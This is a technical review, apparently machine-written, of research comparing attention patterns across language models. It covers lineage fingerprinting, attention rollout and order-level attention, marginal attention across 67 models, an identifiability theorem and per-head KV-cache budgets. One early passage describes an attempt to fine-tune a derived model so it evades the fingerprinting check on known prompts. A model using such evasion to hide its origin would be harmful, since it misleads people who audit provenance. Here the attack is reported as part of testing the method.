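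Each model gets a table with one row per prompt pair and three columns per head, and CKA compares two models' tables. Because the rows are prompt pairs, not tokens, the models can have different tokenisers and different numbers of heads. Llama-2-7B's table has 60 rows and 3,072 columns, and tables of pure noise with this shape would give a CKA of about 0.98. Unrelated models score far lower, so their tables must contain a few strong patterns that differ between models.

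Subtracting the two matrices changes the similarity scores greatly. Llemma-7B, a mathematics model derived from Llama-2-7B, has a similarity of 0.99 to Llama-2-7B with subtraction but only 0.29 when the same method uses ordinary attention matrices. Without subtraction, the unrelated Llama-3-8B scores 0.48, higher than Llemma.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. The area under the ROC curve was 0.9883, which is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The method put about 14 of the 1,188 pairs of derived and unrelated models in the wrong order. REEF, an earlier method that compares hidden representations, reached 0.9867, or about 16 pairs in the wrong order. This difference is too small to show that comparing attention works better.

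The error rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Derived models missed (of 36) | Unrelated models flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0 |

These counts follow from the reported precision, recall and F1 scores. They don't fit well with the paper's summary, which puts derived models above 0.98 and unrelated ones below 0.22. That separation holds for some of the comparisons but not for the whole test set. All the derived models come from one original, so the error rates might differ for other families.

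To try to evade the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a model derived from Gemma 2 to suppress its attention changes on 12 known prompt pairs. Its similarity to the original fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on those pairs but stayed at 0.99 on new ones. They tested only a short attack on a single pair of models.

### Shared data, shared design or inherited weights?

*IAM* and *SmallKV* suggest much the same causes for the resemblance within families. The models have the same design and similar training data, developers sometimes train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), and large models have many simple attention patterns in their deeper layers. Neither paper tests these explanations separately. Comparing Llama with Qwen doesn't separate them either, because the two families differ in design, data and tokeniser.

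A similar design does not seem to be enough to make two models' attention similar. Yi-6B closely follows Llama's design, but its *AttnDiff* similarity to Llama-2-7B is only 0.04. Llama-3-8B, from the same developer as Llama-2-7B, scores 0.23. These scores measure how attention responds to changed words, so the models' attention could still be similar on ordinary text.

In one configuration, Bali and colleagues' refits matched almost perfectly in the first layer but less well in the middle layers. Shared data and design may therefore be enough to produce high scores in some layers, even without distillation or inherited weights, though that comparison has no baseline.

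Similarity scores are very high when the small model inherits weights from the large one. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, made by removing parts of Llama-2-7B and training the rest further, has an *AttnDiff* similarity of 0.99 to the original. Inherited weights may also explain why Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.1-8B reach 0.98 on BBH in *SmallKV*, while the Qwen pairs reach only 0.81 to 0.86. Meta said at the release of Llama 3.2 that it had made the 1B model by pruning the 8B model and then using the outputs of larger Llama models in its training, so this pair combines inherited weights with distillation.

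The evidence that distillation alone makes models similar is weak. Zhang and colleagues report similarities of 0.99 and above for two distilled models, but judging by their names, both seem to have started from the weights of the models they were compared with. FuseLLM-7B would be a better case because it started from Llama-2-7B and learned from the outputs of several models, including MPT-7B. Its reported similarity is 0.996 to Llama-2-7B and 0.785 to MPT-7B, while the similarity between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B is only 0.219.

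These three numbers can't all be right if they come from the same prompts and models. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the three similarities correspond to angles of 5, 38 and 77 degrees. The third angle can't be larger than the sum of the other two, which is 43 degrees, so if the first two similarities are correct, the similarity between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B must be at least 0.73.

To isolate the effect of distillation, one could start two small models from the same random weights, train one on ordinary text and the other on a large model's outputs for that text, and compare both with the large model. Refits would also be an important test for *AttnDiff*, because its unrelated models all come from different families. If two refits with no shared weights also scored above 0.9, a high score could mean that two developers had used the same design and data, without either copying the other's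 model.

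## Order-level attention: comparing models by paths through their layers

Reducing each model's attention on a text to a single matrix makes it possible to compare models without pairing their heads. Averaging the heads within each layer removes the difference in head count, but the models still differ in their number of layers. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combine the layers according to how many times information moves between tokens as it passes through the model. They call the result order-level attention and derive it from the older attention rollout method.

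### Attention rollout

By the later layers, the residual stream at "sat" may already hold information from "cat", so a head that attends to "sat" may be collecting information about "cat". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the input words.

Let X_l be the residual stream before layer *l*, with one row per position, and let A_l be the layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads. If we ignore the value and output matrices and pretend that the layer copies the residual stream itself, then

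X_{l+1} = X_l + A_l X_l = (I + A_l) X_l

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for what stays at its own position. Applying all N layers in turn gives the rollout matrix:

R = (I + A_N) · … · (I + A_2) · (I + A_1)

Abnar and Zuidema also halve each factor, so that every row sums to one.

They tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer. The rank correlation between this effect and the last layer's attention was 0.29 for ordinary attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, this time using gradients to measure each word's importance. The correlations were only 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout is not a dependable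 measure of which words matter.

### Grouping the paths

For two layers, multiplying out the product gives four terms:

(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1

Each term describes a path. Information can stay in place throughout (I), move only in layer 1 (A_1), move only in layer 2 (A_2), or move in both (A_2 A_1). A model with N layers has 2^N such paths, and "N choose k" of them pass through the attention of exactly *k* layers. Order-level attention of order *k* is the average of the matrices for those paths.

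Suppose a two-layer model reads "The cat sat" with these averaged attention matrices:

| From | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| sat | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |

The first-order row for "sat" is the average of the two rows, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). For the second order, layer 2 draws on the three positions with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and each position has already collected information in layer 1:

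0.6 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.2 · (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) = (0.74, 0.22, 0.04)

Now take a three-layer model whose first two layers both attend like layer 1 above and whose third attends like layer 2. It has three first-order paths and three second-order paths, but averaging them again gives one 3 by 3 matrix for each order. The rows for "sat" are:

| Order | Two-layer model | Three-layer model |
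|---|---|---|
| First | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.33, 0.47, 0.20) |
| Second | (0.74, 0.22, 0.04) | (0.67, 0.29, 0.04) |

Corresponding rows are now directly comparable, even though the models differ in depth. First-order attention is the average of all the attention matrices in the model, so paths matter only from the second order onward.

The example also shows why rollout itself is a poor basis for comparison. In a causal model the first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives the first token at least half of its attention in each layer, a path through the attention of three layers leaves at most an eighth of the weight on other tokens, and a path through the attention of 14 layers leaves at most 0.006 per cent. In a 28-layer model, the average path in rollout passes through the attention of 14 layers, and only 3,683 of the 268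 million paths pass through that of three or fewer. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would favour the first tokens in causal models. Liang and colleagues found that rollout looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens.

### Recognising a text from another model's attention

Liang and colleagues compared 12 models. The six masked models, which learned to fill in hidden words, are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with 12 or 24 layers. The six causal models are Qwen2 (1.5B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, with 26 to 42 layers. They tested the models on 1,000 passages, each cut to 50 words, from CoNLL-2012, a collection of annotated documents.

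Before comparing the matrices, they set to zero any weight more than three standard deviations above its row's average and rescaled the rest of the row. This removes strong sinks, but also any other weight that stands out as much. Because the models split words differently, they then resized every matrix to 50 by 50, like an image.

Resizing is cruder than merging tokens into words. Suppose one model splits none of the 50 words, while another splits ten of the first 25 into two tokens each. Word 25 is then token 35 of 60 in the second model, and resizing moves it to about position 29. Such shifts probably make models with different tokenisers look less similar than they are.

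For their main test, Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise which of the 1,000 texts a matrix came from. It learned from four models of two families and then had to recognise the same texts from the matrices of a model from the third family. Guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The accuracies for causal models, in per cent, were:

| Model tested | Rollout | IRNL | ALTI | First order | Second order |
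|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.9 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.6 | 58.1 | 69.3 | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 67.2 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 66.1 | 77.2 | 85.6 | 94.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.7 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 91.9 |

IRNL and ALTI are earlier methods that take the value vectors into account when estimating how much each token contributes to what another position receives. Among the masked models, first-order accuracy was 91.9 per cent for BERT-base and 95.2 per cent for ELECTRA-base. Second-order accuracy ranged from 28.0 per cent for RoBERTa-large to 88.8 per cent for BERT-base.

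These accuracies depend on the classifier and the texts as well as the models. Qwen2-1.5B's first-order accuracy rose from 52.6 to 80.0 per cent when Liang and colleagues switched to film reviews. It also rose to 72.8 per cent when they doubled the number of passages, although there were then twice as many to choose from. They tried three learning rates for each classifier and reported the best result, which may raise the scores a little.

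Their second test needs no trained classifier. It takes one model's matrix for a text and searches the other model's 1,000 matrices for the most similar, using a standard measure of image similarity. The table gives the percentage of searches that returned the right text, averaged over both directions:

| Models | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B | 83 | 75 | 58 |
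| Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B | 94 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2-3B | 95 | 93 | 88 |
| BERT-base and RoBERTa-base | 64 | 46 | 37 |
| BERT-base and ELECTRA-base | 92 | 90 | 86 |
| RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base | 70 | 51 | 40 |

Here the first order does best for every pair, as expected if sinks gather more weight at each step. With the classifier, Qwen2-1.5B's score instead rose at higher orders, reaching 76.5 per cent at the third, but this trend reversed on the film reviews. RoBERTa's lower scores may come from its training data or from its tokeniser, which has a much larger vocabulary than those of BERT and ELECTRA.

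### What recognition can establish

Both tests have a shuffled-document baseline built in, because each correct match competes with 999 wrong ones. A sink on the first token or a tendency to attend to nearby words appears in every text, so it can't explain the high scores. The models must respond in similar ways to something that differs between texts.

That something could be shallow. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's deep heads attend to full stops and commas. If other models' heads do too, the positions of the punctuation marks could identify a passage. Running the matching on passages whose punctuation falls in the same places would show how much of the accuracy remains without that cue.

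Recognition also measures only relative similarity. Two matrices for the same text may differ in most of their weights and still be closer to each other than to any of the other 999.

As a control, Liang and colleagues replaced the weights of the training models with random numbers or shuffled their layers. The classifier then recognised at most 1.6 per cent of the texts from the matrices of normal causal models. Scores stayed at a few per cent even when they used altered copies of a single model for both training and testing. These copies share a tokeniser, so the number of tokens and the resizing evidently aren't enough to identify the texts.

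The controls are weaker evidence about where the similarity comes from. A model with random weights may attend almost evenly regardless of the text, and shuffling a model's layers gives them inputs they never received in training. Both models would fail the test even if the shared design helped trained models develop similar attention. Every comparison was also between two masked models or two causal models, so the results don't show that BERT's attention resembles Llama's.

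### Syntax or position?

Liang and colleagues next asked whether order-level attention contains information about grammar. They built a parser that receives only the matrix, without the words, and predicts each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In "the cat sat", for example, "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" on "sat". They trained the parser on 12,544 English sentences and tested it on 2,077 others.

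With first-order attention, it attached 80 to 81 per cent of words to the correct syntactic head for the base versions of the three masked models, and 62 to 64 per cent for the smaller model of each causal family. Accuracy fell at the second and third orders. For BERT-base, it was 81.3 per cent at the first order, 72.9 per cent at the second and 66.4 per cent at the third.

There is no baseline for a parser that uses only the words' positions. Such a parser could get a fair number of words right, because many English words depend on a neighbour. The rollout results suggest roughly how many. Although rollout varies little between texts, a parser trained on it attached 44 to 54 per cent of words correctly for the causal models and 36 to 50 per cent for the masked ones. Some of this accuracy may come from the text, since the classifier could recognise a good share of texts from rollout. But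 position could account for much of the causal result, and it seems much less able to explain 81 per cent.

Even without this problem, a successful parser would not show that the models' attention follows grammatical links. The parser has several layers of its own and could use indirect clues, such as how much attention function words like "the" receive. Maiorca and colleagues later found that the attention patterns shared across models align only weakly with classical syntax.

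### Using one model's adapter on another

An adapter is a small network that researchers train for a particular task while leaving the language model unchanged. It normally takes the model's residual stream as input, which ties it to that model. Liang and colleagues instead trained adapters on first-order and second-order attention, then applied them to other models' attention without further training.

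They used four tasks: naming the relation between two marked items in a sentence, finding names and similar expressions, labelling parts of speech, and parsing. For an adapter trained on Llama 3.2-3B and applied to Qwen2-1.5B, the scores were:

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B, prompted | Llama's adapter | Adapter trained on Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations (accuracy) | 7.7 | 30.5 | 34.9 |
| Names (F1) | 5.4 | 27.5 | 53.8 |
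| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 3.9 | 57.0 | 74.3 |
| Parsing (correct heads) | 6.2 | 48.0 | 65.4 |

The paper's introduction gives 34.9 per cent as the transferred score for relations, but its results table lists this as the score of Qwen's own adapter.

Liang and colleagues say that transfer loses little accuracy. Their example is an adapter for relations that moved from BERT-base to BERT-large and scored 93 per cent as high as BERT-large's own adapter. The loss is often much larger between model families. In the table above, an adapter for names trained on BERT-large scored 9.7 on RoBERTa-base, while RoBERTa-base's own adapter scored 61.0.

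They also describe the adapter as improving the target model. This is generous, because the adapter never uses the target model's answers or its residual stream. The comparison is between a network trained on thousands of labelled examples and a model given only an instruction. For names, adding five examples to the prompt raised Qwen2-1.5B's score only to 9.2. Gemma 2 9B, however, scored 53.8 without any examples, well above the 9.6 to 24.3 of the adapters transferred to it. The score of a small network trained on the words themselves would also help show whether adapters are useful.

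The transfer does, however, add to the evidence of similarity from the recognition tests. The classifier saw the same texts in training and testing, but the adapter has to handle new sentences, so a rule learned from Llama's matrices must hold to some extent for Qwen's.

Some of that rule could again be about position. The relation adapter receives the positions of the two marked items, and their distance alone may help it predict the relation. In parsing, Llama's adapter scored 48.0 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B, below the 50.5 per cent of a parser trained on Qwen's rollout. The evidence is better for masked models, where BERT-base's adapter found 58.0 per cent of syntactic heads from RoBERTa-base's attention, compared with 35.8 per cent for a parser trained on RoBERTa's rollout. Training an adapter on matrices from unrelated sentences of the same length would provide the missing baseline for all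 four tasks.

### Similar averages, different heads

None of these experiments shows that the models have similar heads. Suppose a layer in one model has one head that always attends to the previous token and another that always attends to the first, while a layer in another model has two heads that each split their attention evenly between those tokens. The two layers have the same average attention, but from the third position onwards, no head in one layer has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any head in the other.

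Averaging can also turn a very weak resemblance between heads into a strong one between models. If any two heads, in the same model or in different ones, have a correlation of ρ, and each model has K heads, the correlation between the two models' averages is

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so K = 336. If the correlation between heads is only 0.01, the averages have a correlation of 0.77. Real heads are not all equally correlated, but averaging has the same kind of effect on them. It keeps what the heads have in common and partly cancels their differences.

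Plain averaging also gives every head the same influence, even one that adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *GMAR* (2025), a version of rollout for image models, instead weights heads using gradients. The second-order calculation also assumes that a head in a later layer passes on whatever an earlier head has brought to the position it attends to. Whether it does depends on the later head's value and output matrices, which the calculation leaves out.

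Attention rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can change the representation at a position before it reaches the next layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for what happens to the model's internal activity.

Liang and colleagues' only evidence on value vectors comes from IRNL and ALTI. For causal models, both gave lower accuracy than first-order attention in every case. Models may therefore be more alike in where they attend than in how much they take from each token. Liang and colleagues suggest that the two methods capture more of what is specific to each model. But they don't explain whether they averaged these measures over the layers or multiplied them through, and multiplication alone could have lowered the scores, as it does for rollout. A fairer comparison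 would average attention weighted by the size of what each head writes, with no multiplication.

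## Attention summed over heads: what 67 models share and what each keeps to itself

Maiorca and colleagues make nearly this comparison. They multiply each attention weight by the size of what the head writes from that token, then add up the results without following paths from layer to layer. Adding over heads gives one number per token, which can be compared across models, and adding over tokens gives one number per head, which can be compared across texts.

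### Marginal attention

Both sums start from the marginal attention that head *h* pays to token *s* in a text of *n* tokens:

m_h(s) = (1/n) Σ_t A_h(t, s) · ‖W_O v_h(s)‖

Here A_h(t, s) is the weight that position *t* gives to token *s*, and ‖W_O v_h(s)‖ is the length of the token's value vector after the output matrix has converted it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had proposed this weighting, because a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the output. The per-token profile *a* and the per-head profile *p* are then

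a(s) = Σ_h m_h(s) / Z

p_h = Σ_s m_h(s) / Z

where Z is the total over all heads and tokens, so each profile sums to one. Maiorca and colleagues average the per-head profile over many documents.

Suppose a model with two heads reads "The cat sat":

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from "The" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Attention from "cat" | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0.7, 0) |
| Attention from "sat" | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) |
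| Total received by each token | (2.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (1.4, 1.3, 0.3) |
| Length of what the head writes | (0.5, 2, 2) | (0.5, 2, 1) |
| Total times length | (1.3, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.7, 2.6, 0.3) |

The last row adds up to 5.7 (the division by *n* cancels). Adding the two heads and dividing by 5.7 gives a per-token profile of 0.35 for "The", 0.56 for "cat" and 0.09 for "sat". Adding the tokens gives head 1 a share of 2.1 / 5.7 = 0.37 and head 2 a share of 0.63.

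Without the lengths, the tokens would get 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and each head would get exactly half. The heads would tie for any text, because the attention weights at each position sum to one in every head. The per-head profile therefore mainly measures how much each head writes. Attention affects it only through how much weight falls on tokens with long or short value vectors.

The per-token profile also largely misses previous-token heads. These heads give nearly every token the same total attention, so they hardly affect which tokens stand out. Trott found them in every seed tested, but two models could differ completely in them and still have the same unweighted per-token profile.

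### Putting 67 models on one axis

The 67 models span 38 families and 28 architectures, and range from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 117 billion. Maiorca and colleagues ran each model on 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a large and mostly English collection. They took a 12,000-character stretch from each document, stopped each model at 2,048 tokens, and scored only the characters that every model had reached.

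Copying each token's score to its characters puts all the models' scores on one axis, but it can distort the comparison. Suppose one model gives "inter" 0.03 and "pret" 0.01, while another keeps "interpret" whole and gives it 0.04. After copying, the word's first five letters score 0.03 and its last four 0.01 in the first model, while all nine score 0.04 in the second. Both models give the word the same total, but it looks less important in the first because copying doesn't add up the scores of its pieces, whereas Clark and colleagues' merging rule does. This probably makes models with different tokenisers look less alike than they are. Copying also gives long words more influence on the result than short ones.

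Early tokens also collect more attention because more positions can attend to them, so Maiorca and colleagues subtract the average of each of 50 stretches of text. They do this with ranks instead of raw scores and then compute a Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of ranks. Ranks also weaken the effect of sinks, since a first token with 80 per cent of the attention gets the same top rank as one with 8 per cent. However, the resulting score does not reflect how unevenly each model spreads its attention.

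### Agreement on the tokens

A model's per-token profile correlates at 0.87 with the average profile of the other 66 models on the same document, but at only 0.02 with their average on a different document (the shuffled-document baseline). Between two individual models, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.01.

The difference between 0.87 and 0.76 comes from averaging. If any two models have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between one model and the average of K others is

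ρ / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

For ρ = 0.76 and K = 66, this is 0.87, as observed. For K = 5 it is 0.85, and Maiorca and colleagues measured 0.84. So 0.76 is the better measure of how similar two models are, while 0.87 measures how close a typical model is to what the models have in common.

More closely related models agree more:

| Pair of models | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.97 |
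| A vision-language model and the text model inside it | 3 | 0.94 |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.89 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 28 | 0.79 |
| Different developer and data | 85 | 0.76 |

Sharing an architecture adds only 0.03 here compared with models that differ in developer and data, and the variation within each group is larger than that.

As with order-level attention, averaging over hundreds of heads could produce this agreement even if the models had no matching heads.

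### How high could it go?

Retrained copies of one model give an idea of the highest score to expect. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia nine times each, changing the starting weights and the way documents fill each training batch, which makes ten copies per size including the original. Maiorca and colleagues compared each copy with the average of the other nine and found correlations of 0.78 for the 14-million-parameter model, 0.87 for 31 million, 0.91 for 70 million, 0.95 for 160 million and 0.94 for 410 million.

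The small drop at the end may come from two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, which van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers with sudden jumps in training loss. The correlation for single pairs of copies at this size is 0.90.

Two models from different developers reach 0.76, while two copies of one model reach 0.90. Some of that gap may come from tokenisation rather than attention, because the copies share a tokeniser and lose nothing when scores are converted from tokens to characters. The comparison is also inexact because the copies' scores cover somewhat longer stretches of text.

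These copies are comparable to the refits of Bali and colleagues, whose middle-layer heads often had only moderately similar counterparts. The two findings are compatible because training can divide the same work differently among the heads and still leave the total attention to each token nearly unchanged.

### Punctuation, scrambled text and word identity

To test whether punctuation explained the similarity in order-level attention across models, Maiorca and colleagues removed punctuation and spaces from the comparison. Agreement with the other models rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.873, so the shared profile does not come only from shared attention to punctuation. But the punctuation was still in the models' input, so it could have influenced how much attention the words beside it received.

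Leaving out the value vectors made little difference, with agreement at 0.861. Agreement was 0.836 on a separate collection of 8,292 natural documents, scored with 12 of the models. It fell to 0.61 on text with little linguistic structure, such as one sentence repeated, random DNA letters or rows of symbols.

Among models that use Pythia's tokeniser, unweighted agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 with the words in random order and 0.60 on random tokens. Much of the agreement doesn't seem to depend on sentences making sense, though the 0.60 figure is provisional because the scrambled texts differ in length.

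A simple explanation would be that the same words attract attention across models, wherever they appear. The comparison with a different document can't rule this out, because changing the document also changes the word at each position. A better baseline would predict a model's profile using only each word's average score in other documents.

Maiorca and colleagues come closest to this with a regression that predicts the shared profile from each word's position, surface form (such as length and capitals), frequency, predictability from the preceding text, and grammatical role. Together these give a correlation of 0.52 on English prose, compared with 0.88 for a single model's unweighted profile. Grammatical role is the best single predictor, and position predicts nothing. The grammatical properties include part of speech, which a word usually keeps even when the text is shuffled, so this result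 needn't mean that the models follow sentence structure. The regression doesn't include which word it is, so it can't rule out the simple explanation.

### What the depth bins compare

Per-head profiles have no common axis like the characters of a document, so Maiorca and colleagues divide each model into ten bins by relative depth and compare how the heads' shares are spread over the bins. These spreads have a correlation of 0.99 when the same model is measured on two halves of the document set, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures.

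These numbers measure how much a model writes at each depth, but not which heads do the writing. If one layer has two heads with shares of 0.5 and 0.1, and the matching layer of another model has two with 0.3 each, both layers count as 0.6. In the results, adding up the heads of each layer before binning leaves the averages unchanged in every group of models.

For individual heads, the only comparison is within a model. The profile from one document correlates at 0.95 with the average over the other 169 documents. Part of this correlation could come from differences between layers, because the stored data gave every head in a layer the same value length, the layer's average. The length of each head's full output, which Maiorca and colleagues recorded separately for every head, is about as stable, at 0.93.

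They conclude that the per-head profile is private to each model. The comparisons by group suggest something weaker:

| Pair of models | Pairs | Correlation over ten depth bins |
|---|---|---|
| A model and one derived from it | 17 | 0.99 |
| Same family | 55 | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different family | 108 | 0.82 |
| Different architecture | 2,031 | 0.37 |

Separately developed models with the same architecture resemble each other about as much as members of one family do, so the spread over depth seems to depend heavily on architecture. Even the correlation of 0.37 suggests that the models have something in common, since shuffling each model's heads across layers gives 0.00. A tendency for later layers to write more in most models would be enough to produce it.

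### From attention to influence

Maiorca and colleagues propose that separately trained models attend to similar tokens because attention tracks how strongly each token influences a model's predictions, and tokens must have similar influence in models that make similar predictions.

To define influence, suppose we slightly change the embedding of token *s*, the list of numbers that encodes it at the model's input. This changes the logits at each later position *t*, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token. The table J(t, s) records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the embedding. All these tables together form the input-output Jacobian. With ‖ ‖ again standing for the square root of the sum of squared entries, the influence of token *s* is its share of the total:

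j(s) = Σ_{t≥s} ‖J(t, s)‖ / Σ_{s′} Σ_{t≥s′} ‖J(t, s′)‖

The connection with attention is easiest to derive for a single attention layer. Head *h* adds A_h(t, s) W_O W_V x_s at position *t*, where x_s is the embedding and W_V the value matrix. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the head's part of J(t, s) is A_h(t, s) W_O W_V. Applying this to x_s gives a vector of length A_h(t, s) · ‖W_O v_h(s)‖, which is the term that marginal attention sums.

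The two quantities still differ in how they combine heads. If one head writes (1, 0) and another writes (−1, 0), marginal attention is 2, while the combined effect is 0. In four trained models, Maiorca and colleagues found that the combined length was at most 17 per cent below what it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions, and that both ways of adding ranked the tokens almost identically. Marginal attention also covers only the direction of the actual embedding, whereas influence covers every direction in which the embedding could change.

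In a model with several layers, information can also take longer paths, which order-level attention includes and marginal attention leaves out. Maiorca and colleagues argue that these paths should have little effect on the ranking, but they acknowledge that one condition of their argument can't hold under causal masking.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between marginal attention and influence was 0.635 over 85 documents. It was 0.534 without the value lengths, and 0.02 when attention and influence came from different documents. The correlation is real but too weak to explain the agreement between models by itself. If influence were all that two models' attention had in common, their agreement would be roughly 0.635 × 0.635 = 0.40, even if their influences were identical. For the agreement to reach 0.76, the correlation would have to be about 0.87. The true correlation may be higher than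 0.635, since the influence figures are estimates from random samples and come from a single small model. If it is not high enough to explain the agreement, the models' attention must have something else in common.

A broader test, on 16 models, supports the same conclusion. Maiorca and colleagues used an estimate of influence that takes less compute, based on the probability of the token that actually came next. Each model's influence had a correlation of 0.68 with the average for models from other families, compared with 0.81 for unweighted attention. Models thus agree more on attention than on influence, which is supposed to explain that agreement, though a noisy estimate of influence could also produce this result.

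Better support comes from Mamba models, which have no attention and process text by updating a fixed-size internal state. The influences of four Mamba models correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the transformers' shared attention profile, compared with 0.50 for the influence of Qwen2.5-0.5B. At least part of the shared profile therefore reflects which tokens are useful for predicting text, whatever mechanism a model uses to read them.

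### The theorem

The theorem concerns two models that receive the same embeddings and produce nearly the same logits. Their logits may differ by at most δ at any position, both on the original text and after moving any single token's embedding by less than some distance R. It also makes three assumptions:

- Smoothness: moving one embedding by a distance *r* changes each J(t, s) by at most M · r.
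- Dependence on the current token: at every position, ‖J(t, t)‖² is at least c · d, where *d* is the number of entries in an embedding and *c* is greater than zero.
- Decay with distance: tokens at least *k* positions back have a total effect of at most ψ(k), measured as the sum of their ‖J(t, s)‖ divided by n√d. This limit falls to zero as *k* grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

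The influences *j* and *j′* of the two models then satisfy

Σ_s |j(s) − j′(s)| ≤ ε

ε = min{2, (2/√c) · min_k (kη + 2ψ(k))}

η = min_{0<r<R} (2δ/r + M · r)

η bounds how much the two models' tables can differ for one pair of positions. One can estimate a slope by moving an embedding by *r* and dividing the change in the logits by *r*. The two models' changes differ by at most 2δ, which adds at most 2δ/r to the difference between their slopes, and curvature adds at most M · r. Summing over pairs less than *k* tokens apart gives the term kη, and the decay assumption bounds the contribution from the remaining pairs. As δ and M approach zero, so does ε, and the influences become the same.

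Maiorca and colleagues call this near-identifiability. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability (whether separately trained models arrive at the same result) from structural identifiability (whether that result recovers the factors that generated the data). The theorem is about statistical identifiability, so it is no evidence that the shared profile picks out the tokens that matter most to the meaning.

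Requiring similar logits after small changes to the embeddings is a strong condition. Training rewards good predictions on real text, and similar predictions alone may not be enough. Nielsen and Marconato (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can give nearly the same probabilities while their internal representations differ. The shared embeddings are another limitation, since two real models usually have their own, often of different widths.

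The bound is also too loose to predict a figure such as 0.87. Maiorca and colleagues found that between a fifth and a third of the dependence on earlier text comes from more than 512 tokens back. Setting *k* to 512 therefore leaves ε at 0.8 or more, on a scale where 2 means no overlap, even if η is zero. A larger *k* reduces this part but multiplies η. Maiorca and colleagues don't use their measurements to evaluate the bound. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect that models with more similar logits will have more similar influences.

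A test of this expectation used 26 pairs of models that share a tokeniser. The further apart a pair's logits were, the less their influences agreed, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Attention followed the same trend within each tokeniser group but not across all the pairs. The test can't isolate the cause, because fifteen of the pairs come from the same six Pythia models, and models of similar size probably resemble each other in several ways besides their logits.

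At the start of training, Pythia-410M's attention had almost no agreement with that of four trained models from other families. Agreement began to rise only once the model predicted text better than a table of word-pair statistics would, and it reached 0.84 by the end. Most of the rise occurred by step 8,000 of 143,000, although predictions kept improving after that. As in the controls for order-level attention, the untrained model's near-zero score is weak evidence about the effect of design.

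Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge the main gap themselves. The theorem covers influence, and only measurements connect influence to attention.

### A memory budget for each head

The stability of the per-head profile has a practical use. A method that deletes entries from the KV cache must decide how many entries each head keeps as well as which ones. If the number depends only on the model, one can work it out once and reuse it for every text. For a model with H key-value heads and room for a fraction B of the cache, head *h* keeps the fraction

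β_h = H · B · p_h

If there are 8 heads and room for one eighth of the cache, a head with a share of 0.25 keeps a quarter of its entries, and a head with a share of 0.05 keeps a twentieth.

The shares in this budget, called Head Mass, differ from the per-head profile above. Maiorca and colleagues take the attention from a second pass in which the model repeats the document, a technique from *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They score each entry by the highest value-weighted attention it receives at any point in that pass, then count how many of each head's entries are among the highest-scoring in the whole model. They average the result over 200 documents.

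The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, with the cache cut to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of its full size. With the full cache, the model scores 95.4. Every row uses the same method to choose which entries a head keeps, so only the budgets differ. "Proportional" budgets come from adding up the scores of a head's entries instead of counting the highest ones.

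| Budget | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for each document, within each layer | 88.4 | 72.8 | 46.5 |
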